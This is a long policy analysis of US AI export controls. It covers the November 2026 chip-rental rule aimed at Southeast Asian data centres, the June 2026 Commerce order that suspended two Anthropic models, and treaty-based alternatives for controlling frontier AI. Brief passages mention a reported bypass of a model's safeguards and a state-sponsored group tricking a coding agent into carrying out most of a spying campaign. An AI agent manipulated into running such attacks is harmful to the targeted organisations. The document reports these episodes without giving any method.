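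The rule affected a sixth country, Israel, through a different provision. BIS requires chip factories such as TSMC's to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and the easiest way to do so is for the designer to hold "approved" or "authorised" status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers headquartered outside Taiwan and country groups A:1 and A:5 can't be authorised. This excludes Israeli designers, and the firm expects immediate disruption for those without approved status. Israel, which spent early 2025 asking for an exemption from the caps, can now buy chips more easily but faces more obstacles to designing them.

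BIS also warned governments directly that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Import restrictions would affect a country's ordinary trade, so even a government that cares little about AI could lose a great deal.

### Renting chips to Chinese companies

The second control requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site will give companies headquartered in China, another embargoed country or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP in total (about 760 H100s or 300 GB200s). WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and notes that the diffusion rule let a buyer own more than twice that amount under its small-order exception, without a licence.

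The limit counts what a data centre's Chinese customers use together. Suppose a Malaysian operator with 10,000 H100s rents 500 to one Chinese company and 300 to another:

800 × 15,800 ≈ 12.6 million TPP

The operator is over the threshold, even though it rents more than 90 per cent of its chips to other customers. Splitting the 800 chips between two buildings does not bring the operator under the threshold if the buildings are networked and share work, because BIS counts linked data centres as one.

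The rule may not stop a Chinese company from renting smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators, each staying below 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s, which is enough for serious work. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours of H800 time to train its V3 model in 2024. The H800 calculates about as fast as the H100, so 760 H100s could supply those hours in five months. The same chips would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, which is too long to train a frontier model.

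BIS tried to close several other routes. The rule covers a customer from a third country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. It still applies after the chips are exported, so an operator that later begins serving Chinese customers also needs a licence, regardless of who imported the chips. According to Morrison Foerster, chips built into a foreign-made product are still covered. American companies are exempt from the five-country requirement but not from this one.

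BIS enforces these rules by relying on suppliers to question data centres about their customers and who owns or controls those customers. If a data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. This is a sensible way for a small agency to get information it could not collect itself. It works less well further down the chain, because an honest Malaysian operator may not know that its Indonesian customer is training a model for a company in Shenzhen.

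The rule exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. If the supplier reports the arrangement, a Chinese video app can rent any number of chips in Singapore to choose which clips its users see, but not to generate clips. The same chips can do both, so BIS would have to know what software a customer is running to tell whether the exemption applies.

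Operators already above the threshold must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide these applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial a Chinese company faces if it wants to own the same hardware in the same building. BIS may see renting as less dangerous because an operator can cut off a tenant, but it has not published the factors it will weigh.

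### Whether the law covers renting

BIS called the control "a logical extension of existing controls", because a Chinese company that can't buy H100s gets much the same benefit from renting them. Lawyers are less sure that Congress gave BIS the power to expand its controls in this way.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises BIS to regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. According to WilmerHale, BIS had earlier advised that a cloud provider was not exporting anything because it "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over remote use but has not become law. WilmerHale reads that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed new authority. The support suggests this but does not prove it, because agencies often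 ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have.

BIS answers that it regulates the chips, not their rental. This position is strong for new shipments because the agency has long refused exports over what the buyer planned to do with the goods, and it can object to renting chips to a Chinese developer on the same grounds.

BIS's authority over chips already abroad is harder to establish. BIS argues that moving a chip from a permitted use to a prohibited one counts as a transfer within the country, which the act covers. That argument fits an operator that takes on its first large Chinese customer in 2027, but it fits poorly if the operator has rented to the same Chinese company since 2024, because it has not changed what it does with its chips. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition such an operator would break by continuing without a licence.

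A court may never settle the question. The act exempts BIS decisions from most court review, so a challenger would probably have to show that the agency had acted entirely outside the statute. Most operators also need to keep buying American chips, and BIS could still refuse the next licence for a Malaysian company that won its case. Public comments are due by 19 January 2027, and Congress could end the dispute by passing the bill.

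### How the named countries responded

Singapore's reputation was most at stake because Megaspeed is based there. Its government said on 16 November that it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get round other countries' laws. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reports that ministries were already talking to American officials about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. The newspaper said the likely result was a two-tier market, with strict licensing for local operators and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

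The next day Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States check chips in Singapore. He said that Singapore does not enforce other states' export controls but would act against businesses that used the country to evade them. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* also reports that he defended the trade figures, saying that Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there. Wong expected Singapore to manage the loss of transshipment business and was more concerned about local companies' access to chips.

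Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, on 17 November. They agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for continued access, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). Singapore had thus begun negotiating for better terms before the licence requirement took effect.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply. Three days before the rule came out, his ministry had begun checking with customs officials whether chips had been re-exported and, if so, whether legally. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, so it has a lot to lose from a long dispute with its main chip supplier.

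Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her country was "prepared" and did not want to be a hub for sending American goods on to China. Indonesia asked its industry how the rule would affect investment. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials had raided a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request. Ang writes that they found server racks with the graphics chips missing, which suggested the chips had never been installed.

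None of these governments disputed the US government's right to control the chips. Their tone was milder than that of Poland or Switzerland in early 2025, perhaps because the accusation against them was more specific. A Swiss minister could ask what Switzerland had done wrong, but officials in Singapore and Indonesia were already investigating a company in their own country.

Businesses worried most about delays. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, expected new projects to be held up for months and said that lenders would wait until they knew when chips would arrive. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* reports his view that operators with Chinese customers would be hit hardest, followed by traders and "anyone who wants to own their own chips", such as telecoms companies and research institutes. Firms that rent chips from an American cloud company would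 be less affected. The diffusion rule would also have pushed buyers towards renting this way.

### The old system and the new one

The table shows how a locally owned company would fare with an order for 5,000 H100s, which is too large for the diffusion rule's small-order exception.

| Buyer's country | Diffusion rule, as published | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | No licence, after signing a certificate | No licence |
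| Poland, Switzerland, India | Licence, approval expected up to the country cap | No licence |
| Saudi Arabia | Licence, approval expected up to the country cap | Licence, approval expected, no published cap |
| UAE | Licence, approval expected up to the country cap | No licence for listed buyers; otherwise a licence, approval expected |
| Malaysia, Singapore | Licence, approval expected up to the country cap | Licence, case-by-case review |
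| China | Licence, refusal expected | Licence, refusal expected; case-by-case review for H200s exported from the US |

The diffusion rule capped chip exports to about 150 countries, while BIS now requires licences for about 45, including the two dozen or so under embargo. Well over a hundred governments have gained from the change, including nearly all those that protested in 2025. For the five newly named countries, whether the new system is better depends on the size of the order. A Malaysian company with a small order would have been better off under the old rule, which let it buy 1,700 H100s a year without asking for approval. A company that wanted 100,000 might do better now if it can persuade BIS to grant a licence, because there is no published cap.

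The diffusion rule was more predictable on paper, because BIS had published its limits through 2027, though not how long approvals would take. Today a company in Kraków needs no licence, but Washington could add Poland to the list of restricted countries without warning. Malaysian companies have faced three sets of terms in less than two years: a published cap, then unrestricted purchase, then case-by-case review.

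Washington also has more room to bargain. Under the diffusion rule, a government could at most have doubled its allocation by giving security assurances. The Emirati terms had no published ceiling, and they included investment in American data centres and a requirement that two companies become American. The United States can now offer to remove a country from the list or exempt certain companies, and it can threaten to add other countries. Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, thought the new controls could serve as a "fresh bargaining chip" in Trump's talks with Xi Jinping. Security controls are less effective as warnings if other governments suspect they can be bargained away.

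Neither system gave countries a usable test. BIS published two broad criteria for Tier 1 in 2025 but never explained how it had applied them to Portugal or Israel. The 2026 criterion, the risk of diversion, is narrower and better supported by evidence, at least for the four Southeast Asian countries, but BIS still decides how much risk is too much. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for exports of American AI chips from its territory, the kind of control Washington had been asking for. Sixteen months later Malaysia was on the list anyway, and BIS has not published what the country would have to do to be removed.

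## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models

A company that can't buy chips can still use an American model over the internet. The diffusion rule didn't restrict that kind of access, and the US government had never used export controls to restrict it until June 2026, when the Commerce Department did so for two Anthropic models. For two weeks, no customer, American or foreign, could use either model.

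### From 12 June to 1 July

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, for defending computer systems against attack.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, after a report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Such letters impose a licence requirement on a named company without a public rule. The government had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

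The order mainly required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That covered anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including a Canadian engineer in San Francisco on a temporary visa, even if she worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

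The law firm HSF Kramer's note *License to Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for providing Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. This let Anthropic restore the model to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

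He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one. Mythos 5 returned only for the American organisations. Anthropic said it was still working with the government on access for other partners, including foreign ones, although it no longer needed a licence to supply them.

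### How using a model became an export

The diffusion rule controlled possession of the weights. Lutnick's letter applied to people who never receive them.

Commerce relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A provision of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A provision of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Both provisions concern exports, so the letter was lawful only if Anthropic exports something when a person in Paris asks Fable 5 a question.

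BIS issued advisory opinions on software other than AI models in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and they were still on its website in June 2026. In them, it treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules if the provider transferred no technology or source code. The House of Representatives seems to have read the law the same way, since in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote use.

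For foreigners inside the United States, the question is whether using a model counts as a "release" of controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the design or the source code.

Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good reason to think that a model can be subject to export controls, but it doesn't establish that a person who uses a model has received it.

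The government could try to close that gap by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, selling answers is arguably similar to handing over the model. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Under the EAR, giving a foreign national in the United States the machine-readable version of a program does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation also takes vast numbers of requests, so the argument would justify limits on heavy users or on Chinese laboratories, but hardly a ban on a Canadian lawyer who asks twenty questions a day.

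A more promising theory is that the export consists of the models' answers, which users do receive. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the EAR defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as software for cyber attacks. An answer containing that information might therefore be a controlled export. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not a class of answers, and identified no controlled item that the answers would help to build. Most of Fable 5's answers have nothing to do with hacking. To ban all foreign use on this theory, Commerce would have to show that the company's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about that.

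The order's breadth is also hard to reconcile with its legal basis. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that public reports about the models' hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the provision names particular countries, and the lawyers know of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person. Commerce could answer that a company unable to tell a Canadian from a Russian can't apply a narrower rule. That would explain why Anthropic had to stop serving people it could not identify, but not why it needed a licence to serve a customer it could identify, such as a British ministry.

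Commerce could also have used the control on model weights in entry 4E091, which was still formally in the regulations. Enforcing it would have embarrassed an administration that had denounced the rule, and would have achieved very little. Almost nobody who lost access in June would have needed a licence under it, because the weights were not leaving Anthropic's servers and the entry exempted permanent employees of American companies.

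Sanctions law might have been an alternative, since the Treasury already restricts the supply of some cloud services to Russia. But the main sanctions statute forbids controls on "informational materials", a term that arguably covers a model's answers.

The sceptics have the better argument under BIS's own past guidance. Rozenshtein nevertheless considers the authority plausible, and courts tend to defer to the government on national security. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company. The government therefore never had to defend its reading of "export" before a judge, and it has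 not disowned that reading.

### What allied governments and businesses lost

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and without any contractual remedy. They are right, but the immediate commercial damage was probably small, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. Legion told the court that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform", which is a strong claim given how briefly the model had been available.

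Losing Mythos 5 was potentially more serious, because its users were looking for weaknesses in their systems before attackers found them. CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank, argues that the order hurt defenders even though it was designed to stop attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence. But they describe the danger as a future one, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords.

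Defenders who lost access could have turned to open-weight models, which nobody can switch off remotely. A test published in July gives some idea of how well these could substitute. The British and American government AI testing institutes measured Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released that month, on a simulated company network that took 32 steps to penetrate. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so the gap would have been narrower for an ordinary customer. The test also measured skill at attack, which is only a rough guide to how well a model helps defenders.

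The political reaction was stronger than the practical loss alone would explain, but it was reasonable because foreign governments were thinking about the next order. Euronews wrote that the episode confirmed a European fear that the United States could suddenly shut off its most powerful technology. *Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government on AI, called the order a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. The order also revived demands for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing power under a country's own control.

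The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, three days after the order. Fortune (2026) quotes Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, saying that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" by the difference in treatment. At a lunch on 17 June attended by Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that if Washington could cut off access overnight, it would harm European economies and the American companies. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, raised the same worry.

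Macron's warning resembles the complaint by Microsoft's president that the diffusion rule had made American supply look unreliable. The point was stronger in 2026 because the chip caps would have affected few countries in the near term, whereas every foreign customer lost access to Fable 5 on the same evening. It is harder to establish whether customers then moved elsewhere. CEPA says that Chinese competitors gained ground, but three weeks is too short to separate the effect of the order from the steady improvement of Chinese models.

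### The letter and the diffusion rule compared

The two measures differ on nearly every point that matters to a foreign customer.

| | Diffusion rule | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Published text, four months before companies had to comply | Private letter, in force at once |
| Criteria | Closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, with listed exemptions | Two named models, no stated threshold |
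| Allies | Companies from 18 partners could hold the weights, and API use was free for all | Every foreign person needed a licence, including allies |
| Ways to object | Public comments, and licence applications under a published review policy | Licence applications, with no published standard for granting them |

The lack of notice can be defended. BIS wrote the diffusion rule mainly for models that did not yet exist, so it could give four months' notice. If a model already on sale can help a hostile state break into a power grid, four months is far too long. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that this order did not follow a transparent process based on technical facts. The government can put an urgent order into effect immediately and give its reasons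 a week later. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) what evidence the department had used, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

The department did not publish a standard. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) objects that, because the matter was settled through private letters, nobody outside the talks knew what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government. Public accounts conflict about whether Anthropic had refused an earlier request to fix the problem. The letter was aimed at a particular dangerous ability, while the diffusion rule relied on a crude computing threshold. But developers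 could have checked their plans against that threshold, and they could not have learned from the letter whether their next models would be safe to sell abroad.

Secrecy also made the government's motive hard to judge. Anthropic was in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that some observers suspected the government of singling the company out, and that Commerce could have ended the speculation by publishing guidance. Anthropic says that other companies' models could do the same things. If true, this would support the suspicion, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so.

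The 2025 rule placed allies in different tiers, and Poland objected to ranking below Germany. The June 2026 order applied the same prohibition to Germans, Poles and Chinese. When Commerce relaxed it, the published terms distinguished between organisations in the United States and everyone else, and gave no preference to the 18 partner countries in the 2025 rule's top tier. Semafor reports that American officials had worried about Mythos going to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a telecoms company in South Korea, which was a Tier 1 country.

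Anthropic could in theory have applied for licences, but that procedure suits a shipment of chips, with one buyer and a purchase order, much better than a service for hundreds of millions of people. Foreign governments had even fewer options. Under the diffusion rule, they could offer security assurances in return for a larger chip allocation. In June 2026 they had nothing comparable to offer, and no American agency was responsible for hearing their case.

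The letter also faced fewer checks inside the US government. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said it rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

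### Voluntary review, with a licence threat behind it

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers can show the government a frontier model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Axios reported an August deadline for a formal process to assess models' cyber capabilities.

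Voluntary review could delay foreign users' access, as happened with OpenAI's next release. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said it was limiting the launch at the government's request, as a short-term step, and expected wider availability within weeks. Other customers, including foreign ones, had to wait even though OpenAI had announced no licence requirement.

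Companies have a strong reason to agree to such requests. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the executive order. A developer that declines a voluntary review risks a compulsory order on the evening of its launch. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest a more predictable method. Once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it, it could publish a temporary control in a part of the control list reserved for new items, so that every developer would see the threshold.

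When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, report serious failures of its safeguards quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments should give the government a better chance of finding problems before a model has foreign users. They do not cover how much warning those users would get if the government found a problem later.

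The November 2026 rule on remote access covered chips and did not require a licence to query an American model. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, BIS has an exported chip to regulate, but Anthropic's foreign customers were using a model that had not been sent abroad.

A Polish bank therefore faced fewer formal restrictions in December 2026 than it would have under the diffusion rule. It could use any American model that a developer was willing to sell it, and if the developer agreed to install a closed model on the bank's own computers, 4E091 no longer restricted the transfer. But for the most capable models, developers were deciding the release timing and the first customers in private talks with American officials, which did not include the bank.

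## What the rule shows about access set by one state

Some writers treat the diffusion rule as a preview of how a government would share AI that nobody else could match. CNAS (2025) argued that July that the caps had still sent other countries a clear signal, namely that the United States was "willing and able to control AI compute access". The same inference extends to a more extreme case, in which one state, or one project run by several states, controls the most advanced AI and everyone else has to ask for it. It needs five premises:

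- The controller decides alone which countries get what.
- Partners may use the technology, but ownership and training stay within a small circle.
- The terms can change whenever the controller's government does.
- Countries outside the circle have no vote and nobody to appeal to.
- All of this lasts only while nobody else offers a good substitute.

The rule never took effect, which limits what it can show. BIS never refused a chip export under a country cap, so the rule can't show how officials would have treated Poland once its allocation ran out. It is better evidence of what the government that issued it wanted, because officials published the tiers and limits as law and expected companies to comply, but their successors wanted something different. Any wider conclusion also has to draw on how the US government later treated actual buyers and users in the Gulf agreements, the June 2026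 order and the November 2026 controls.

### Who decides on the list

The record supports the premise that the state controlling the exports decides alone which countries get access. BIS chose the eighteen partners and never explained why it included Spain but not Portugal. The US government also chose the five countries that needed new licences in November 2026.

Companies and foreign governments helped to end the rule, so the United States did not decide alone whether to keep its country list. A state that controls access in the future might face similar resistance.

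A single AI project might also face less opposition than the rule did. Poland, Switzerland and Israel asked for a better tier and did not get one. The companies with the most influence were American firms that wanted to sell abroad, and a single project could remove much of their reason to object. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to build frontier AI. Chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it, and licensed buyers in participating states could get the chips after the training run. The paper acknowledges that this would concentrate development further, from perhaps four projects to one. Nvidia would then have a guaranteed customer for every chip it could make, and little reason to lobby for sales to foreign data centres, such as those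 in Johor, Malaysia.

Foreign suppliers would still have some leverage over such a project. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, suggests that "middle powers" should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States denies them its best models. (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines these as places with no frontier developer but enough market power or regional influence to affect how others deploy models.) Forethought admits that the threat is far outside what politicians would now consider. The diffusion rule shows how the state controlling access could weaken this threat. It put the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which could have disrupted the chip supply, in Tier 1, where they had the least reason to try.

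### Use without ownership

A company in a Tier 2 country could use American models over the internet but could not normally hold their weights. A validated data centre there needed permission to train a frontier model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this as a deliberate compromise between keeping control and promoting exports.

The strongest objection is that BIS, which said it was trying to stop chips and weights from reaching China, may have restricted ownership only because foreign data centres might leak them. If so, a controller without that worry, or with better security, might share much more.

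A Malaysian company that met all the conditions for approved data centres would still have faced a limit on chips and needed permission to train a frontier model. Fear of leaks doesn't fully explain these restrictions. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Leicht interprets the framework as an attempt to trade access for alignment, in which a great power attaches conditions to its exports to tie other countries to itself and shut its rival out of their markets. BIS put more weight on security than Leicht does, but security and alignment are compatible aims.

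Controlling chips also differs from controlling models, so we can infer little about one directly from a cap on the other. When chips are scarce, sending one to Malaysia leaves one fewer for Ohio. Model weights are easy to copy and impossible to recall, but a developer can sell a model's answers to millions of people and stop at any time. A state that controlled the best model would therefore have good reason to allow wide use of it, which earns money and can be cut off, while strictly limiting access to the weights.

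This objection corrects the inference but doesn't refute it. The diffusion rule already treated models in this way. But the rule can't show how a controller would behave if it had too few chips to serve everyone. Answering foreign users' questions takes computing power that domestic users may want, and BIS never had to choose between them.

### Terms that change with the government

Malaysian companies faced three sets of terms for buying chips in less than two years, and in June 2026 every foreign customer lost access to two Anthropic models in one evening. The record supports this premise more strongly than the others.

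Woodward and Rogoyski argue that countries are coming to rely on frontier models for cyber defence, and that most could not replace one if the producing state withdrew it. Unlike an ordinary supplier failure, such a withdrawal can happen faster than any organisation can buy a replacement. The 2025 tiers and the exemptions of June 2026 suggest that the producing state can also restore access selectively, and it can ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its partnership with Washington.

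Woodward and Rogoyski argue that attackers keep their access to AI models when defenders lose theirs. Criminals and hostile states can download open-weight models and remove the safeguards, or misuse an ordinary commercial account. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked its coding agent into carrying out most of a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. A country could therefore lose its best defensive tools while still facing attacks that use models nearly as good. They acknowledge that much of this evidence comes from one company's account of how others misused its product, and that nobody has independently verified how successful the campaign was.

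Most changes since January 2025 have arguably made access easier. More than a hundred countries escaped the caps, and Fable 5 was back on sale within three weeks. American developers also earn more and more from foreign customers, so cutting them off is costly. But Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse an instrument once they have tried it, and that commercial interest did not prevent the June order. A hospital or an electricity company also needs to know that the system will work on a particular day, so the average level of access over two years is the wrong measure for it.

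### Whether a charter would bind the controller

The Trump administration could drop the diffusion rule because it was an ordinary national regulation. A joint project founded by treaty could give other countries votes and make the terms of access harder to change. This possibility is the best objection to the premises that the terms can change and that outside countries have no power over them, because such a project would be a different kind of institution from one state setting the rules.

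Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for such a project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The note says many of its details are probably wrong, but they are specific enough to compare with the rule.

| | Diffusion rule | Forethought's draft |
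|---|---|---|
| Who decides | BIS | Member states, with votes in proportion to their shares |
| Inner circle | The United States and 18 partners | The United States and eight other founders, all from the 18 |
| How others join | No published procedure | Buy shares and accept the rules |
| Advanced chips for outsiders | Up to the caps, or more with approval | Not among their listed benefits |
| Model use for outsiders | No new restrictions | Restricted access for states "in good standing" |
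| Training very large models | Permission needed at approved sites outside Tier 1 | Permission needed everywhere |

The draft is more open than the diffusion rule in one important respect. A country willing to invest and follow the draft's rules can join unless two-thirds of the members vote to keep it out. China could apply, and Portugal would at least have known in 2025 what it had to do to join.

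The two are otherwise very similar. Forethought chose the founding members from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and the places most important to the chip supply chain, leaving out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join. BIS's list appears to have had much the same core. But the draft is stricter on chips for countries that stay outside than the rule was, since it lists the ability to buy H100s or better among the benefits of membership. Under the draft, a state that trained a very large model without permission could also lose all AI-related trade.

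The voting rules show how far the charter would bind Washington. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or whether a country is in good standing, would take two-thirds. If only the founders voted in favour, they would have

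52 + 15 = 67 per cent

The United States would then need almost all of them. It could no longer cut off a country by letter, as it did in June 2026. But the other shareholders could not restore a country's standing without American consent either, because they would have at most 48 per cent.

A small change in the details could remove the protection. Companies can own shares but can't vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and the treaty counted only voting shares, the American share of the vote would be

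52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5 per cent

which is enough for a major decision without a single ally. Forethought's main text guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, but its draft treaty leaves that condition out.

Outsiders would receive profits but very little influence. Half of the shares for countries in good standing are split equally and half by population. If nearly every country qualified, India, with about 18 per cent of the world's people, would get around 0.9 per cent of the project. Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment have a board seat.

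A treaty also needs safeguards against a government that wants to break it. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, so Forethought proposes switches that would let any founder's leaders disable the data centres. It would also divide the encrypted weights among the founders if that proves technically feasible. Encryption protects stored copies well but is less effective once a model is running, because the chips need usable weights. The switches would matter most then, but a government that planned to seize the data centres would try to disconnect the switches first.

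The United States has accepted such limits before, in Intelsat, which was founded in 1964 and built and ran the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes, though it could have built the system alone. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed votes worth 12.5 per cent from other members, so some Europeans had to agree. The founders had promised to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent. The United States also gave up management of the system, which an American company had run.

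Intelsat is good evidence that a charter can bind a state with a large technological lead. But the United States had special reasons to accept one. It wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and a satellite system needs ground stations on other countries' soil. European governments considered threatening to build a rival but realised that they couldn't, so their pressure did not persuade Washington. Armed forces also had their own satellites, whereas a frontier AI model could serve a bank and an army equally well. Forethought recognises that the military stakes are higher for AI, but replies that the United States also depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites.

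A charter might even leave outsiders with less leverage. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that other countries could press a single leading state to share its model weights by threatening war or withholding parts that its chip factories need. Such threats are less likely to work against a group of governments with more combined power. Germany, as a member, would have a vote in the project, but Brazil, as an outsider, might find the group harder to bargain with than the United States alone.

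### Substitutes and the example of GPS

The terms a state sets for access matter much less if its customers can get chips and models elsewhere, and harsh terms encourage them to try. Harithas (2025), an analyst at CSIS, predicted that Tier 2 countries might together develop a "Third Way", with AI good enough to give them some independence, and gradually move away from American control.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility alone led others to build their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. China built BeiDou, Russia revived GLONASS, and Europe paid for Galileo despite having been allied with the United States for decades. Woodward and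 Rogoyski conclude that even allies will duplicate a vital service if one state controls it, because promises to keep it running are never fully credible.

The comparison with Galileo is better at explaining why allies want alternatives than at predicting whether they will get them. Galileo did not begin its first services until December 2016, but it could still catch up because finding a position is a fixed task, and a system that does it well remains useful for years. Frontier AI keeps advancing, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. European companies also built Galileo's satellites, whereas a European data centre would usually have to buy its AI chips from Nvidia.

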